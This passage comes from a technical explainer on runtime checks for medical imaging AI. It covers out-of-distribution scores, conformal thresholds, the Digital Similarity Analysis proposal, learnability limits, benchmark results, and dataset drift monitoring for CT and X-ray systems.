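Some checks use a second network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. The maker trains it only on development scans. If xᵢ is the value of pixel i in the original, x̂ᵢ is its value in the rebuilt image and N is the number of pixels, a common score is:

E = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here Σᵢ means a sum over all the pixels. Anthony and Kamnitsas explain that these methods rely on the error being high for unfamiliar images. It may not be, because much of the error may come from missing grain, which is random and can't be reproduced from a short list of numbers. If noise-reduction software lowers the standard deviation of the grain from 20 to 10 Hounsfield units, that part of the error falls from 400 to 100. The hospital's smoothed scans could therefore look more familiar than the company's own test scans. A check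 that used this score would have to flag unusually low errors as well as high ones.

PCA can do a small-scale version of reconstruction by rebuilding a scan's features from the components it keeps. The table gives four scores for each of three scans in the two-feature example. The last two columns use one component, and the reconstruction error is the sum of the squared errors in the two features.

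| Noise and sharpness, in standard deviations from the mean | Squared straight-line distance | D², both features | D², one component | Squared reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 and +1.5 | 4.5 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 0 |
| +1.5 and −1.5 | 4.5 | 11.25 | 0 | 4.5 |
| −3 and −3 | 18 | 11.25 | 11.25 | 0 |

If the check keeps only one component, the distance misses the grainy, blurred scan and the reconstruction error misses the heavily smoothed one. A check that has to discard many components could use both scores.

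### Setting the threshold

The limit of 9.21 depends on the features being normally distributed, and real features may not be. Konz and colleagues avoided that assumption by scoring each familiar image against all the others and setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores, which should wrongly flag about 5% of suitable images. On new images from the familiar source, the false alarm rates in four datasets were 5%, 8%, 0% and 15%. The 15% came from a small set of abdominal scans, whose 1,800 training slices contained far fewer independent examples because slices from one patient resemble each other.

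Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe a method based on rank. The maker sets aside n suitable scans, called calibration scans, and doesn't use them to build the score. For a score where high means unusual, a new scan's p-value is:

p = (1 + number of calibration scans that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 calibration scans score at least as high as the new scan, the new scan's p-value is 5/1000, or 0.005. A check that refuses scans with a p-value of 0.01 or less would refuse this one.

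If the new scan is suitable, it comes from the same source as the other 999, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 and has a 5 in 1,000 chance of being in the top five. The method works with any of the scores above and doesn't require the features to be normally distributed.

The check requires suitable new scans to come from the same population as the calibration scans. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) states this condition as exchangeability, which means that shuffling the two groups together would not change any probabilities. If the company calibrates the check at its test sites and the hospital's patients are heavier than the patients there, their scans will be noisier and the false alarm rate will probably exceed 1%.

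Calibrating on the hospital's own scans would solve this, but someone has to confirm that those scans are suitable. If the noise-reduction software was already running when the hospital collected them, the check would treat smoothed scans as normal.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible sets of calibration scans, and each hospital has only one set. With 999 calibration scans and a threshold of 0.01, the hospital's long-run false alarm rate has a 95% chance of being between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With 99 calibration scans, the range is from almost zero to 3.7%. With fewer than 99, the check could never flag anything, because the smallest possible p-value, 1/(n + 1) for n calibration scans, would be above the threshold. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter guarantee that holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but a check that meets it can miss more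 of the unusual scans.

All the p-values at one hospital are computed using the same calibration scans. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, if those scans happen to have low scores, the p-values of all new scans will tend to be too small. This matters most when a hospital combines many p-values to look for drift.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A check that gave every scan a random score would satisfy it but detect unsuitable scans no better than chance. The probability that a scan is suitable also depends on how common unsuitable scans are and how well the score detects them, so a p-value of 0.005 does not mean that the scan has a 0.5% chance of being suitable.

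### What training data and test data can each show

All three methods were built to measure a scan's distance from the training data, which indicates whether the network had similar examples to learn from. The safety argument depends on whether anyone has measured the network's accuracy on similar scans, which is indicated by the scan's distance from the test data.

Comparing a scan with the training data can give a different result from comparing it with the test data. A scanner model may be common in the training data but missing from the test data. The opposite can happen when a company tests its network at a new hospital, on a scanner that was not in the training data. If the network does well there, the company has good evidence that it works on images from that scanner. A check that uses only the training data might still reject those scans.

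A scan can also be close to test scans on which the network did badly. If the detector missed half the nodules in the 40 grainiest test scans, the check should refuse an equally grainy new scan, even if it closely resembles the training and test scans. The maker could roughly estimate the detector's success rate on a new scan from its results on the 50 most similar test scans. If the detector had found the main nodule in 45 of them, its true success rate on such scans could plausibly be from about 79% to 96%.

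Test sets are often much smaller than training sets. The network described earlier that computes thin slices from thick ones was tested on only 83 scans, far too few to estimate a covariance matrix for 464 features. The maker also has to keep the calibration scans separate from the scans that define the comparison. Comparing a scan with test data is therefore much more practical with a short list of features.

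### Digital Similarity Analysis

Most of these methods come from technical research, but *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Coleman, 2026) proposes a similar check as a policy measure, called Digital Similarity Analysis (DSA). The Paragon Health Institute, a US health policy organisation, published the paper in May 2026. Manufacturers would offer DSA voluntarily. Before a doctor used an AI device on a patient's image, DSA would compare the image with the device's training and test data. If the image was very different, the doctor could decide not to use the device, ask for extra confirmation of its output, or trust the output less.

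The DSA score would combine four measurements:

- the image's similarity to the training data as a whole
- the percentage of training images that are highly similar to it
- its similarity to the test data as a whole
- its similarity to the closest single test image

Coleman gives the test data more weight because manufacturers use them to validate the device's performance. He adds that a training image's effect on the network depends on training settings that only the manufacturer knows. He is right to prioritize the test data, but a combined score can hide a poor match with them. Suppose similarity runs from 0 to 1, with two measurements for each collection, and the test measurements count double. An image from a scanner that is common in the training data but missing from the test data might score 0.9 and 0.8 for training similarity and 0.3 and 0.4 for test similarity. An image moderately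 similar to both collections might score 0.5 and 0.5 for training and 0.5 and 0.55 for test. Both images would have a weighted average of 0.52. It would be better to report the test similarity separately or require a minimum value for it.

A low percentage of similar training images can be misleading. If 1% of 20,000 training images come from a certain scanner, a new scan from that scanner may resemble only a very low percentage of them, although 200 examples could be plenty. A close match with one test image is also weak evidence, because the network may have got that image right by luck.

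Coleman leaves open how to measure similarity and lists several existing algorithms. One is the Structural Similarity Index Measure (SSIM), which engineers developed to compare an image with a degraded copy of itself. It compares brightness, contrast and pattern in matching patches of the two images. For two patches x and y with the same average brightness, and leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero, it is:

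SSIM = 2σₓᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ²)

Here σₓ² and σᵧ² are the variances of the pixel values in the two patches, and σₓᵧ is their covariance, which is high when the same pixels are bright in both. Suppose one patient is scanned at two doses, and the anatomy contributes a standard deviation of 40 Hounsfield units to both patches, while the grain contributes 10 to one and 20 to the other. The covariance is then 1,600, the variances are 1,700 and 2,000, and SSIM is 0.86. If two different patients are scanned on the same machine at the same dose, their ribs and blood vessels are in different places, so the covariance and SSIM may both be close to zero. SSIM can therefore change much more with the patient than with the dose.

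Other algorithms on the list, such as SIFT and ORB, find distinctive points in one image and look for them in another. Coleman notes that image-analysis algorithms have worked well in tasks such as recognising faces and finding duplicate images. Software for those tasks should ignore differences between cameras, but a runtime check needs to detect differences between scanners, so these pairwise measures will probably respond mainly to anatomy. An experiment could test this by comparing scores for one patient's soft and sharp reconstructions with scores for different patients' scans reconstructed with the same kernel.

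Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD), also on Coleman's list, is more promising because texture measurements don't require two patients' anatomy to line up. FRD compares two collections of images. It uses the means μ₁ and μ₂ and the covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ of their radiomic features:

d² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and FRD is the logarithm of d. With a single feature, d² is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If noise has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in one collection, and a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of 6 in the other, d² is 9 + 16 = 25, so d is 5. One scan has no spread to compare, so Konz and colleagues use only the straight-line distance from the mean for single images. DSA could do the same, but would then lose the part of FRD that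 compares variation.

Coleman wants manufacturers to keep their training and test images confidential. DSA would also avoid copying the device's internal features, which are trade secrets. The manufacturer, or an outside company with a secure cloud service, would hold the images, and hospitals would upload patients' scans for comparison. However, patients' scans would then leave the hospital, and the check would depend on an internet connection, which could be a serious drawback for software that prioritises suspected strokes.

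Some comparison checks could run inside the hospital without revealing any images. For a Mahalanobis distance with 464 features, the manufacturer would need to supply only the 464 averages and about 108,000 covariance values. The nearest-neighbour method needs a vector for every development scan, as would DSA's search for the closest test image. Individual vectors reveal more about the data than averages and covariances do.

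Coleman calls DSA a hypothesis and says its thresholds still need empirical testing. He also says that flagging an image as an outlier does not predict that the device will fail on it. Comparing DSA with other approaches, he says it doesn't require a large collection of real-world scans, but to learn how often it raises false alarms at a hospital, a manufacturer would need suitable scans like that hospital's own. He expects the cost to be low because many hospitals could share the same software. That is plausible for running the comparison, but each device would still need its own tested threshold.

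### Why no score catches every unfamiliar scan

Better features and more data can improve any of these checks, but there is a theoretical limit. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues proved that a detector that learns only from familiar data is not guaranteed to approach the best possible performance for every kind of unfamiliar data, even as it gets more data to learn from. The result applies to any method that can choose between accepting and flagging an image.

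Suitable and unsuitable scans can overlap in the features a check measures. A scan of a heavy patient at a permitted dose may have the same noise and sharpness as a scan of a thin patient at a dose the company never tested. A check that uses only those two features can't accept one scan and refuse the other. The best threshold depends on how common unsuitable scans are and what they look like, and the development data contain no information about either.

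Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that must hold for learning to succeed. For a runtime check, let R_in be the error rate on suitable scans, R_out the error rate on unsuitable ones, and α the weight given to unsuitable scans. The condition is:

min[(1 − α)R_in + αR_out] = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out

The right-hand side is zero, because accepting every scan makes R_in zero and refusing every scan makes R_out zero. But when the two kinds of scan overlap, no single rule can make both zero. The left-hand side is then above zero for any α between 0 and 1, so the condition fails.

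Fang and colleagues found broad conditions under which learning fails even without overlap. Roughly, a detector of limited flexibility can't correctly separate familiar from unfamiliar scans in every possible arrangement of the two. A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the impossibility results to AUC, so they don't arise only from having to choose a threshold.

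Comparison checks can still be useful despite the theorems. Fang and colleagues also proved that detection is learnable under certain restrictions, including for images whose content and style clearly differ from the training images. A chest X-ray sent to software for retinal photographs is one such image. A chest CT reconstructed with a slightly sharper kernel is much closer to the difficult cases.

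Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning, called non-uniform learnability, which doesn't require a single amount of data to be enough in every case. Even under this definition, a hospital can't tell in advance whether it has enough data for the next kind of unsuitable scan.

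A maker therefore has to decide which kinds of unsuitable scan its check should catch. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) lists seven ways in which medical images can differ from those a system was trained on: type of scan, body part, viewing angle, image quality, acquisition protocol and processing, the disease or structure of interest, and patient group. Hong, Yue and colleagues also agree that a check should respond only to differences that matter for the task. For the nodule detector, the company could decide to check for sharp kernels, low doses and smoothing by other software, pick features that respond to each, and measure how many such scans the check catches.

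## Benchmark tests of comparison checks

Researchers usually test a check on public collections of images. They train a network on images from one source and set aside other images from that source as the familiar test set. The unfamiliar set contains images from elsewhere, perhaps from another scanner, another body part or patients with another disease. The check scores every test image, and the researchers report how well the scores separate the two sets, usually as an AUC.

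*OpenMIBOOD*, a 2025 benchmark of 24 methods on 14 datasets, traces how these tests developed. In 2020, Cao and colleagues compared 16 methods on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides. Each method had to reject unrelated pictures, badly prepared images, and images of a condition the network had never learned. In 2023, Vasiliuk and colleagues moved to 3D CT and MRI scans and included scans from different machines. They found that comparing the distribution of brightness values could work about as well as methods that use a network's deeper layers. In the same year, Anthony and Kamnitsas reported, as described earlier, that the best layer depends on what is unusual about the image.

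### Wrong body part or new scanner

A check's test result depends heavily on which images are in the unfamiliar set. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) tested its check on 50 brain MRI images and 50 other images, which were photographs, X-rays and non-medical pictures. The check caught all 50 of the other images and wrongly rejected one MRI image, giving 99% accuracy and a 2% false alarm rate. With only 50 MRI images, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be from almost zero to 11%. The paper acknowledges that the test is small and leaves out harder cases, such as brain CT scans and damaged MRI slices.

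Designers of larger tests rank unfamiliar images by difficulty. *MARVEL* (2026) treats skin images of similar cancers taken with a different device as a hard case, close to the familiar images. Images of another body region differ more, and everyday photographs differ most.

OpenMIBOOD shows how large the difference can be. One of its networks recognises dividing cells in 50-pixel-wide squares cut from images of tissue slides. Another uses brain MRI scans to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people with normal cognition. Some of each network's test images differ from the familiar ones mainly in the scanner used. The table gives the false alarm rate at the threshold where each score flags 95% of the unfamiliar images.

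| Score | Cells, two other slide scanners | Cells, other sample types and stains | Brain MRI, one withheld scanner | MRI of hearts and abdomens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last hidden layer | 88% | 37% | 22% | 0% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, last hidden layer | 88% | 35% | 14% | 0% |
| ViM (features and output combined) | 88% | 47% | 11% | 0% |
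| Network's own confidence | 94% | 63% | 87% | 54% |

OpenMIBOOD's definition of this measure is ambiguous, but the published values must be false alarm rates. They are all whole multiples of 1/251 for the cell images and 1/181 for the brain scans, and the benchmark tests 251 familiar cell images and 181 familiar brain scans.

All three feature-based scores that use only the last hidden layer or combine it with the output easily reject images of the heart or abdomen. On cell images from another slide scanner, they would have to reject nearly nine in ten suitable images to catch 95% of the unsuitable ones. Their performance on brain scans falls in between. A whole brain scan probably contains more evidence about the scanner than a tiny square of tissue does, but the brain result also comes from a single withheld scanner, a Siemens Vision, which may be unusually easy to recognise. The researchers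 realigned its images, which originally had a different orientation from the others, so that a check couldn't use orientation as a clue.

*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that some detectors perform poorly even on extreme changes. In OpenMIBOOD, a method called DICE had an AUC of 0.24 on the heart and abdomen scans, so it usually ranked them as more familiar than the brain scans.

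### What an AUC means in false alarms

Many papers report only an AUC, which makes a check look more usable than it is. Suppose the scores of suitable and unsuitable scans both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the AUC is 0.95. If the hospital accepts a false alarm rate of 1%, the check catches only half of the unsuitable scans. At 5%, it catches about three quarters. To catch 95% of unsuitable scans, it has to reject a quarter of the suitable ones.

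The Mahalanobis distance computed from the last hidden layer had an AUC of 0.59 on the cell images from other slide scanners. Under the same assumptions, a check with that AUC and a 5% false alarm rate would catch about one unsuitable image in ten.

The makeup of a test set can also distort results. On average, each unfamiliar set in the cell benchmark has 24 times as many images as the familiar set, whereas most scans in a hospital are suitable. This imbalance doesn't affect the AUC, but it affects any measure based on the share of flags that are correct. OpenMIBOOD points this out and reports a combined measure to limit the distortion. The 251 familiar cell images also come from only five slides, so the false alarm rates are based on far fewer than 251 independent samples.

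### Tuning on the change being tested

The Mahalanobis distance from all layers, called MDSEns in the benchmark, did far better than the other methods on images from new slide scanners. OpenMIBOOD attributes this to the network's early layers, which respond to edges and colours, so their outputs change with the scanner. MDSEns had an AUC of only 0.72 on images of a different cell type from the same scanner and laboratory. This lower sensitivity to cell type would be an advantage for the nodule detector, because its check should respond to the scanner and not to the disease.

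However, MDSEns combines the distances from the different layers using weights learned from examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. OpenMIBOOD drew the unfamiliar tuning images from the same collections as many of its test images, though it kept the individual images separate. Several of those collections came from other scanners or laboratories. The two slide scanners in the table were not in the tuning collections, so the 2% does not come from tuning on those machines. Still, the method had learned from examples how a change of scanner affects each layer, and a company facing an unknown scanner may have no such examples.

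The other methods benefited too, since OpenMIBOOD tuned their settings on the same mixture. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling* also searches for settings separately on each benchmark. This is reasonable because researchers originally tuned most of these methods on everyday photographs. OpenMIBOOD found that the methods' ranking on photographs does not carry over to medical images. But a hospital can use only one setting and doesn't know which change it will encounter.

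A better test would use some kinds of change to tune the check and others to measure its performance. The company with the nodule detector could choose the check's layers and threshold using sharp kernels, then test it on low-dose scans and on scans smoothed by other software. If the check did well only on sharp kernels, the company would know that it could not rely on the check to detect other kinds of change.

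### When the scanner and the disease change together

A check can also reach a high AUC by detecting a difference other than the one it is meant to detect. *CLASP* (2026) uses 181 scans of healthy brains from one collection, OASIS-3, as familiar images. Its unfamiliar images are 1,125 scans of patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, from another collection, BraTS. The two sets differ in patients, hospitals and scanners, and possibly in the software that prepared the scans. OpenMIBOOD, which uses the same two collections, notes that BraTS resampled its scans and removed the skull from them before release. A score based on any one of these differences could separate the two sets perfectly.

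The nodule detector's check must accept patients with cancer. If the maker tested the check on healthy people from permitted scanners and cancer patients from other scanners, a check that simply rejected cancer patients would get an excellent result. In the breast MRI experiment described earlier, Konz and colleagues found that distance from healthy scans rises with disease.

CLASP's chest X-ray test better separates the effect of different findings from the effect of a different image source. The familiar images are normal X-rays and X-rays showing pneumonia, and the unfamiliar ones show other findings. Both sets come from the same NIH source, so a difference in score probably reflects the findings. A separate set of children's X-rays tests a change of patient group.

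Researchers can test for scanner and disease at once by varying each while holding the other fixed. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025), a study of software that looks for brain lesions, uses this design. It divides healthy people's scans into 139 from machines with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla and 105 from 3-tesla machines. It also divides stroke patients by four levels of lesion size and two groups of scanners, giving eight groups of 34 to 79 people. An equivalent test for the nodule detector would use four groups, with permitted and unlisted kernels each used to scan patients with and without nodules. A good check would flag only the two groups scanned with unlisted kernels.

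### Whether a high score predicts a wrong answer

Even a test that isolates the scanner only measures how well a score separates sources. Suppose the nodule detector is wrong on 10 of 100 scans from scanner A and 10 of 100 from scanner B. A check that rejects every scan from B and none from A would have an AUC of 1 for telling the scanners apart. It would prevent 10 wrong answers and discard 90 right ones, which is what the hospital could expect from rejecting 100 of the 200 scans at random.

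OpenMIBOOD reports its networks' accuracy on familiar images but not on images from the other scanners. Its results therefore can't show whether the high-scoring images were the ones the networks got wrong. The two failure-detection benchmarks mentioned at the start measured errors directly and found that distance does not reliably predict them.

In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both separation and loss of accuracy. They used CT scans of 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer, taken between 2005 and 2017 to plan radiotherapy. Their networks predict the risk over time of four outcomes: death, and the return of the cancer in the same place, in nearby tissue or elsewhere in the body. The team divided the scans by one DICOM field at a time: pixel spacing, exposure time, slice thickness or X-ray tube current. For slice thickness, for example, they trained networks on 2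 mm scans and tested them on 100 other 2 mm scans and 100 scans with 2.5 mm slices. They trained one network for each combination of field and outcome, 16 in total.

All 16 networks were less accurate on the unfamiliar settings. Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy with the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a network ranks in the right order of risk, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For predicting death, the C-index barely changed when slice thickness changed (0.658 to 0.657), but fell from 0.743 to 0.682 when tube current changed. The largest fall, from 0.89 to 0.59, was for predicting the cancer's spread elsewhere in the body when exposure time changed.

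Nine standard detectors recognised the unfamiliar scans poorly. Averaged over the four fields, their AUCs ranged from 0.41 to 0.55 depending on the method and the outcome. Many were below 0.5, which is worse than chance. Zhao and colleagues explain that these methods treat a larger output value as a sign of more confidence, which it isn't in a network that predicts survival.

This is weaker evidence against comparison checks than it may seem. All nine detectors rely on the network's output, and the study did not test the Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbours. Some unfamiliar scans differed very little from the familiar ones; for example, the familiar tube current was 300, and the unfamiliar range started at 305. The software resampled every scan to a common resolution before the network processed it, which probably removed part of the difference in pixel spacing and slice thickness.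 Because the team defined the groups by DICOM fields, a header check on the same field would have separated them perfectly.

Zhao and colleagues also propose their own score, HazardDev. For each period, it subtracts the average risk among the training patients from the risk the network predicts, then adds up the differences. Its AUCs were somewhat better, ranging from 0.52 to 0.65. The differences keep their signs, so the score ranks patients by their total predicted risk. A hospital that used it as a runtime check would tend to reject the patients with the worst outlook, including those scanned at permitted settings.

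The study then compared how well HazardDev detected each change with how much the change reduced accuracy. Across the 16 combinations, the correlation was 0.258 and the rank correlation was 0.050. Zhao and colleagues conclude that easily detected changes are not reliably the harmful ones.

That conclusion fits the earlier benchmarks, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. With 16 points, a measured correlation of 0.258 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. The losses of accuracy are also noisy, because the cancer returned in nearby tissue in only 134 of the 2,366 patients, and a test group of 100 would contain about six such cases. Nobody was scanned at both settings, so the two groups also contain different patients. A paired design, like the reconstructions with two kernels described earlier, would measure the loss far more precisely.

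### Checks on the network's output

Checks on the output target errors more directly. The simplest flags a scan when the network assigns a low probability to its own answer, so it misses wrong answers with a high probability. For example, one network in OpenMIBOOD identifies instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery. When it labelled an instrument in a familiar image as a grasper, the average probability was 79%. On images from operations on pigs, with robotic instruments it had not been trained to identify, the average probability for the same label was 94%.

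Similarly, the brain network was usually more confident on images from an unfamiliar type of MRI sequence, so its confidence had an AUC of 0.19 for detecting them. On the brain benchmark, feature-based scores had an average AUC of 0.92, and scores based only on the output averaged 0.52.

Hong and colleagues explain why low confidence is not the same as an unfamiliar scan. A network may be uncertain because the image is ambiguous, because the network learned the task badly, or because the image comes from a different source. For example, a faint nodule can make an image ambiguous even when the scan is suitable. Most methods that estimate uncertainty learn only from familiar data, so their training does not prepare them for a new source.

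Another approach is to run several networks and see whether they agree. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* describes a system, published in October 2025, that monitors software for finding bleeding in the brain. Five separate networks analyse the same CT scan as the main system. If most agree with its answer, the radiologist can have more confidence in it. If few do, the radiologist should look more closely. The method doesn't need access to the main system's internal workings, so a hospital could use it with a commercial product.

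The team tested it on more than 2,900 CT scans with one commercial system and one freely available one. On scans that showed bleeding, acting on the warnings improved accuracy by up to 38% in relative terms, with false alarms below 1%. False alarms here are correct answers that the five networks flagged as doubtful, not suitable scans that a runtime check rejected. On scans without bleeding, acting on the warnings gave a net benefit at the rate of bleeding typical of emergency departments, but at the lower rates among inpatients and outpatients, the extra reviews outweighed the benefit.

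Stanford Medicine also reports that the method failed to detect a wrong answer in 4% of cases, which could mean 4% of all scans or 4% of the wrong answers. If the main system were wrong on 8% of scans, failing on 4% of all scans would mean missing half of the errors.

The description gives no results for a change of scanner, only a suggestion that the method could help detect one. In support of this, the five copies of the segmentation network that De Fauw and colleagues ran side by side disagreed strongly on scans from an unfamiliar machine. But networks trained on similar scans can make the same mistake. If a sharp kernel makes all five label a solid nodule calcified, they will agree with the main system and falsely reassure the radiologist. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that ensembles can fail to detect OOD images.

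A comparison check could catch that scan because of its texture, whatever the networks' answers. It would miss a wrong answer on a difficult but ordinary scan, where the five networks might disagree. It would also flag scans that look different but for which the AI system gives the right answer. A hospital that uses both checks should keep their warnings separate, since a radiologist would need to respond differently to "this scan is unlike the tested ones" and "other networks disagree".

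### Testing a group of scans at once

Some changes are too small to recognise on one scan but clear across several hundred. Suppose a new scanner raises a distance score by 0.3 standard deviations. The score then separates individual new scans from reference scans with an AUC of only 0.58. But if the hospital compares the average of 250 new scans with the average of 2,000 reference scans, the difference is about 4.5 times its standard error, which would almost never happen by chance.

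Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, tested comparison checks on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They drew groups of images with a changed mix of scanners, sexes or diagnoses, and repeated each test 200 times. One method compared the network's outputs for each new group with those for a reference group, and another compared feature vectors.

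With 250 mammography examinations, comparing outputs detected 25% of the changes in the mix of scanners. Comparing features detected at least 80%, except when the features came from a network with random weights. When the share of women among the chest X-rays changed, comparing outputs detected less than 5% of the changes. When the share of patients with the disease changed, comparing outputs worked much better than comparing features, which detected fewer than half of the changes on average. Running both tests together detected more than 80% of nearly every kind of change in groups of 1,000 images. When nothing had changed, the tests raised a false alarm in about 5% of groups, as intended, though somewhat more often on the mammograms.

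Roschewitz and colleagues got the best results using features from networks trained without labels, including one trained only on everyday photographs. Features from networks trained to recognise disease were less sensitive, probably because that training encourages the networks to ignore differences unrelated to the diagnosis.

A hospital also needs to know what changed, because a rise in positive results could come from sicker patients or from a new scanner. In a method by Roschewitz and colleagues, software estimates the disease rate in the new group from the network's outputs, resamples the reference group to match that rate, and compares the features again. If the difference disappears, the disease rate caused it; if it remains, the images themselves have changed. If resampling removes a difference in the outputs but not in the features, both the disease rate and the images have changed.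 With 500 images, or 250 mammography examinations, the method correctly identified a change of scanner 89% of the time on average. With 1,000 images, it correctly identified mixed changes 85% of the time.

Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a change of scanner from a change in the kind of patient. Their scanner tests also mostly changed the proportions of machines already in the collection, so they don't show how the method would respond to a scanner model absent from the reference images. A group test can't protect the first patient scanned on a new machine, because the hospital must collect a few hundred scans before running it.

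### Testing the monitor as software

In runtime verification, a software engineering practice, one program monitors another as it runs and checks its behaviour against written requirements. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) applies this to neural networks. Developers write down the system's requirements, identify each input, intermediate result and output where something could go wrong, and attach a suitable monitor to each one that carries a real risk. They test the monitors before deployment and keep logs afterwards. The paper's example is a system that diagnoses heart disease from heart traces, ultrasound videos and patient records, where a monitor on only one of the three inputs would miss faults in the others.

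The framework can include header checks, comparison checks and output checks in one system, but Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues report no new experiments. They rely on other researchers' tests of each method and say that nobody yet fully understands how widely these methods work.

They argue that a monitor is easier to test than the network it watches, because the monitor gives only a yes or no answer. They suggest it may be enough to test whether a check for unfamiliar images flags artificially altered ones. That would be a useful test of whether the software works, but it would not show whether the altered scans resemble those from a new scanner or whether the nodule detector gets them wrong. Their advice to keep logs partly addresses this gap, because developers can later find failures the monitor missed and adjust it.

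## Evidence from hospital records over time

A hospital can also use its logs to examine scans as a group and detect changes too small to see in any single scan. Smaller changes take many more scans to detect. The mean noise of n independent scans has a standard error of 1/√n standard deviations, so if a CT scanner upgrade raises the noise by 0.3 standard deviations, the mean of 100 scans shifts by 3 standard errors. A shift at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance in about 1 in 370 such groups.

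A shift of 0.1 standard deviations would take 900 scans to reach the same level, and the network would process all of them before the alarm. Also, 100 series from 25 patients contain less information than 100 series from 100 patients, because series from the same patient are not independent.

### CheXstray

Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) described an early monitoring system for medical images in *CHEXSTRAY*. They designed it to give warnings without needing the correct diagnoses, which hospitals rarely have in time. The system monitors three sources of information about chest X-rays: DICOM header fields such as age, view, manufacturer and tube current; feature vectors from a network that compresses each image; and the probabilities that the diagnostic network gives for ten findings.

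Every day, the system compares the last 30 days of X-rays with a reference period. For fields with categories, such as sex, it uses a chi-square test. For numbers, it uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of the reference patients were under 60 and 55% of this month's patients are, the gap at age 60 is 0.15, and the statistic is the largest gap at any age. The system then merges all these differences into one score:

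score = Σᵢ αᵢ (mᵢ − ζᵢ) / ηᵢ

Here mᵢ is this month's difference on measure i, and ζᵢ and ηᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that difference in ordinary months. The weight αᵢ is larger for measures that tracked the network's accuracy in the reference data. Soin and colleagues flip the sign, so a falling score means the scans are becoming less like the reference.

The researchers tested the method on a Spanish X-ray collection that retains examination dates. They used X-rays from 2013 as the reference and the 11,509 from 2014 to simulate incoming data at a hospital. In one experiment, they replaced the X-rays from June onwards with ones that were difficult for the network to classify. In another, they added side views, which the network was not trained to read, to simulate a failed header filter. The network's AUC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85, and the score fell to about −4. When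 they also removed the front views, the AUC fell to about 0.75 and the score to about −8. In the last experiment, they added three pediatric X-rays for every original one and did not use header fields. The score dropped sharply, while the AUC for pneumonia dropped less.

The score and the accuracy fell together each time, which is encouraging, but the tests favored the system. Soin and colleagues had added hard cases to the reference data to set the weights, and the first experiment also tested hard cases. With equal weights, the curves for easy and hard streams were close together. The side views differed in a header field that the system monitored. A department would also notice without software if three-quarters of its patients were suddenly children. None of the experiments changed the scanner, and Soin and colleagues list equipment among the cases they did not explore.

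### Real X-rays through the pandemic

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a real change rather than a simulated one. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020, a period that includes the arrival of COVID-19. One test compared feature vectors from the images, another compared a diagnostic network's outputs for 14 findings, and a third combined the two. Each comparison drew 500 X-rays from one 30-day period and 500 from another, with 30 days between the two periods.

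The combined test detected the start and end of the first wave, both after a delay. Over the same months, the network's average AUC hardly changed. Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking accuracy is a poor way to detect changes in patients. For a hospital deciding whether to switch off an AI system, it matters more that a real and obvious change in patients set off the alarm without any visible loss of accuracy. The average AUC may have hidden some loss, however, because in other experiments averages over all the findings changed by less than 3% while results for individual findings changed more. The diagnoses treated as correct also came from software that reads radiologists' reports, and the pandemic could have affected that software's accuracy too.

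The moving comparison stops raising an alarm about three months after a lasting change, because both periods then contain only the new kind of scan. If the hospital with the nodule detector installed noise-reduction software, this test might raise an alarm in the first weeks and then stop flagging smoothed scans, even though the company never tested the detector on them. CheXstray's fixed reference avoids this problem, as would a reference made of the company's own test scans.

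Kore and colleagues also changed the mix of patients artificially to see how large a change the tests could detect. With 4,000 X-rays in each group, the combined test detected the change when they replaced 5% of one group with patients aged 18 to 35, but they had to replace 30% when the added patients were over 65. This may be partly because only 6% of the patients were young to begin with, so the replacement nearly doubled their share, while 62% were already over 65 and their share rose only to about 73%. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the tests detected extra inpatients (57% of the total) more easily than extra outpatients (19%).

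Sample size had a strong effect. When the researchers added men, the test needed 4,000 X-rays per group and 40% replacement to reach the usual significance level of 0.05. With 500 per group, it never reached that level. A large hospital may take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one could need months, and few hospitals take that many cardiac MRIs in a year.

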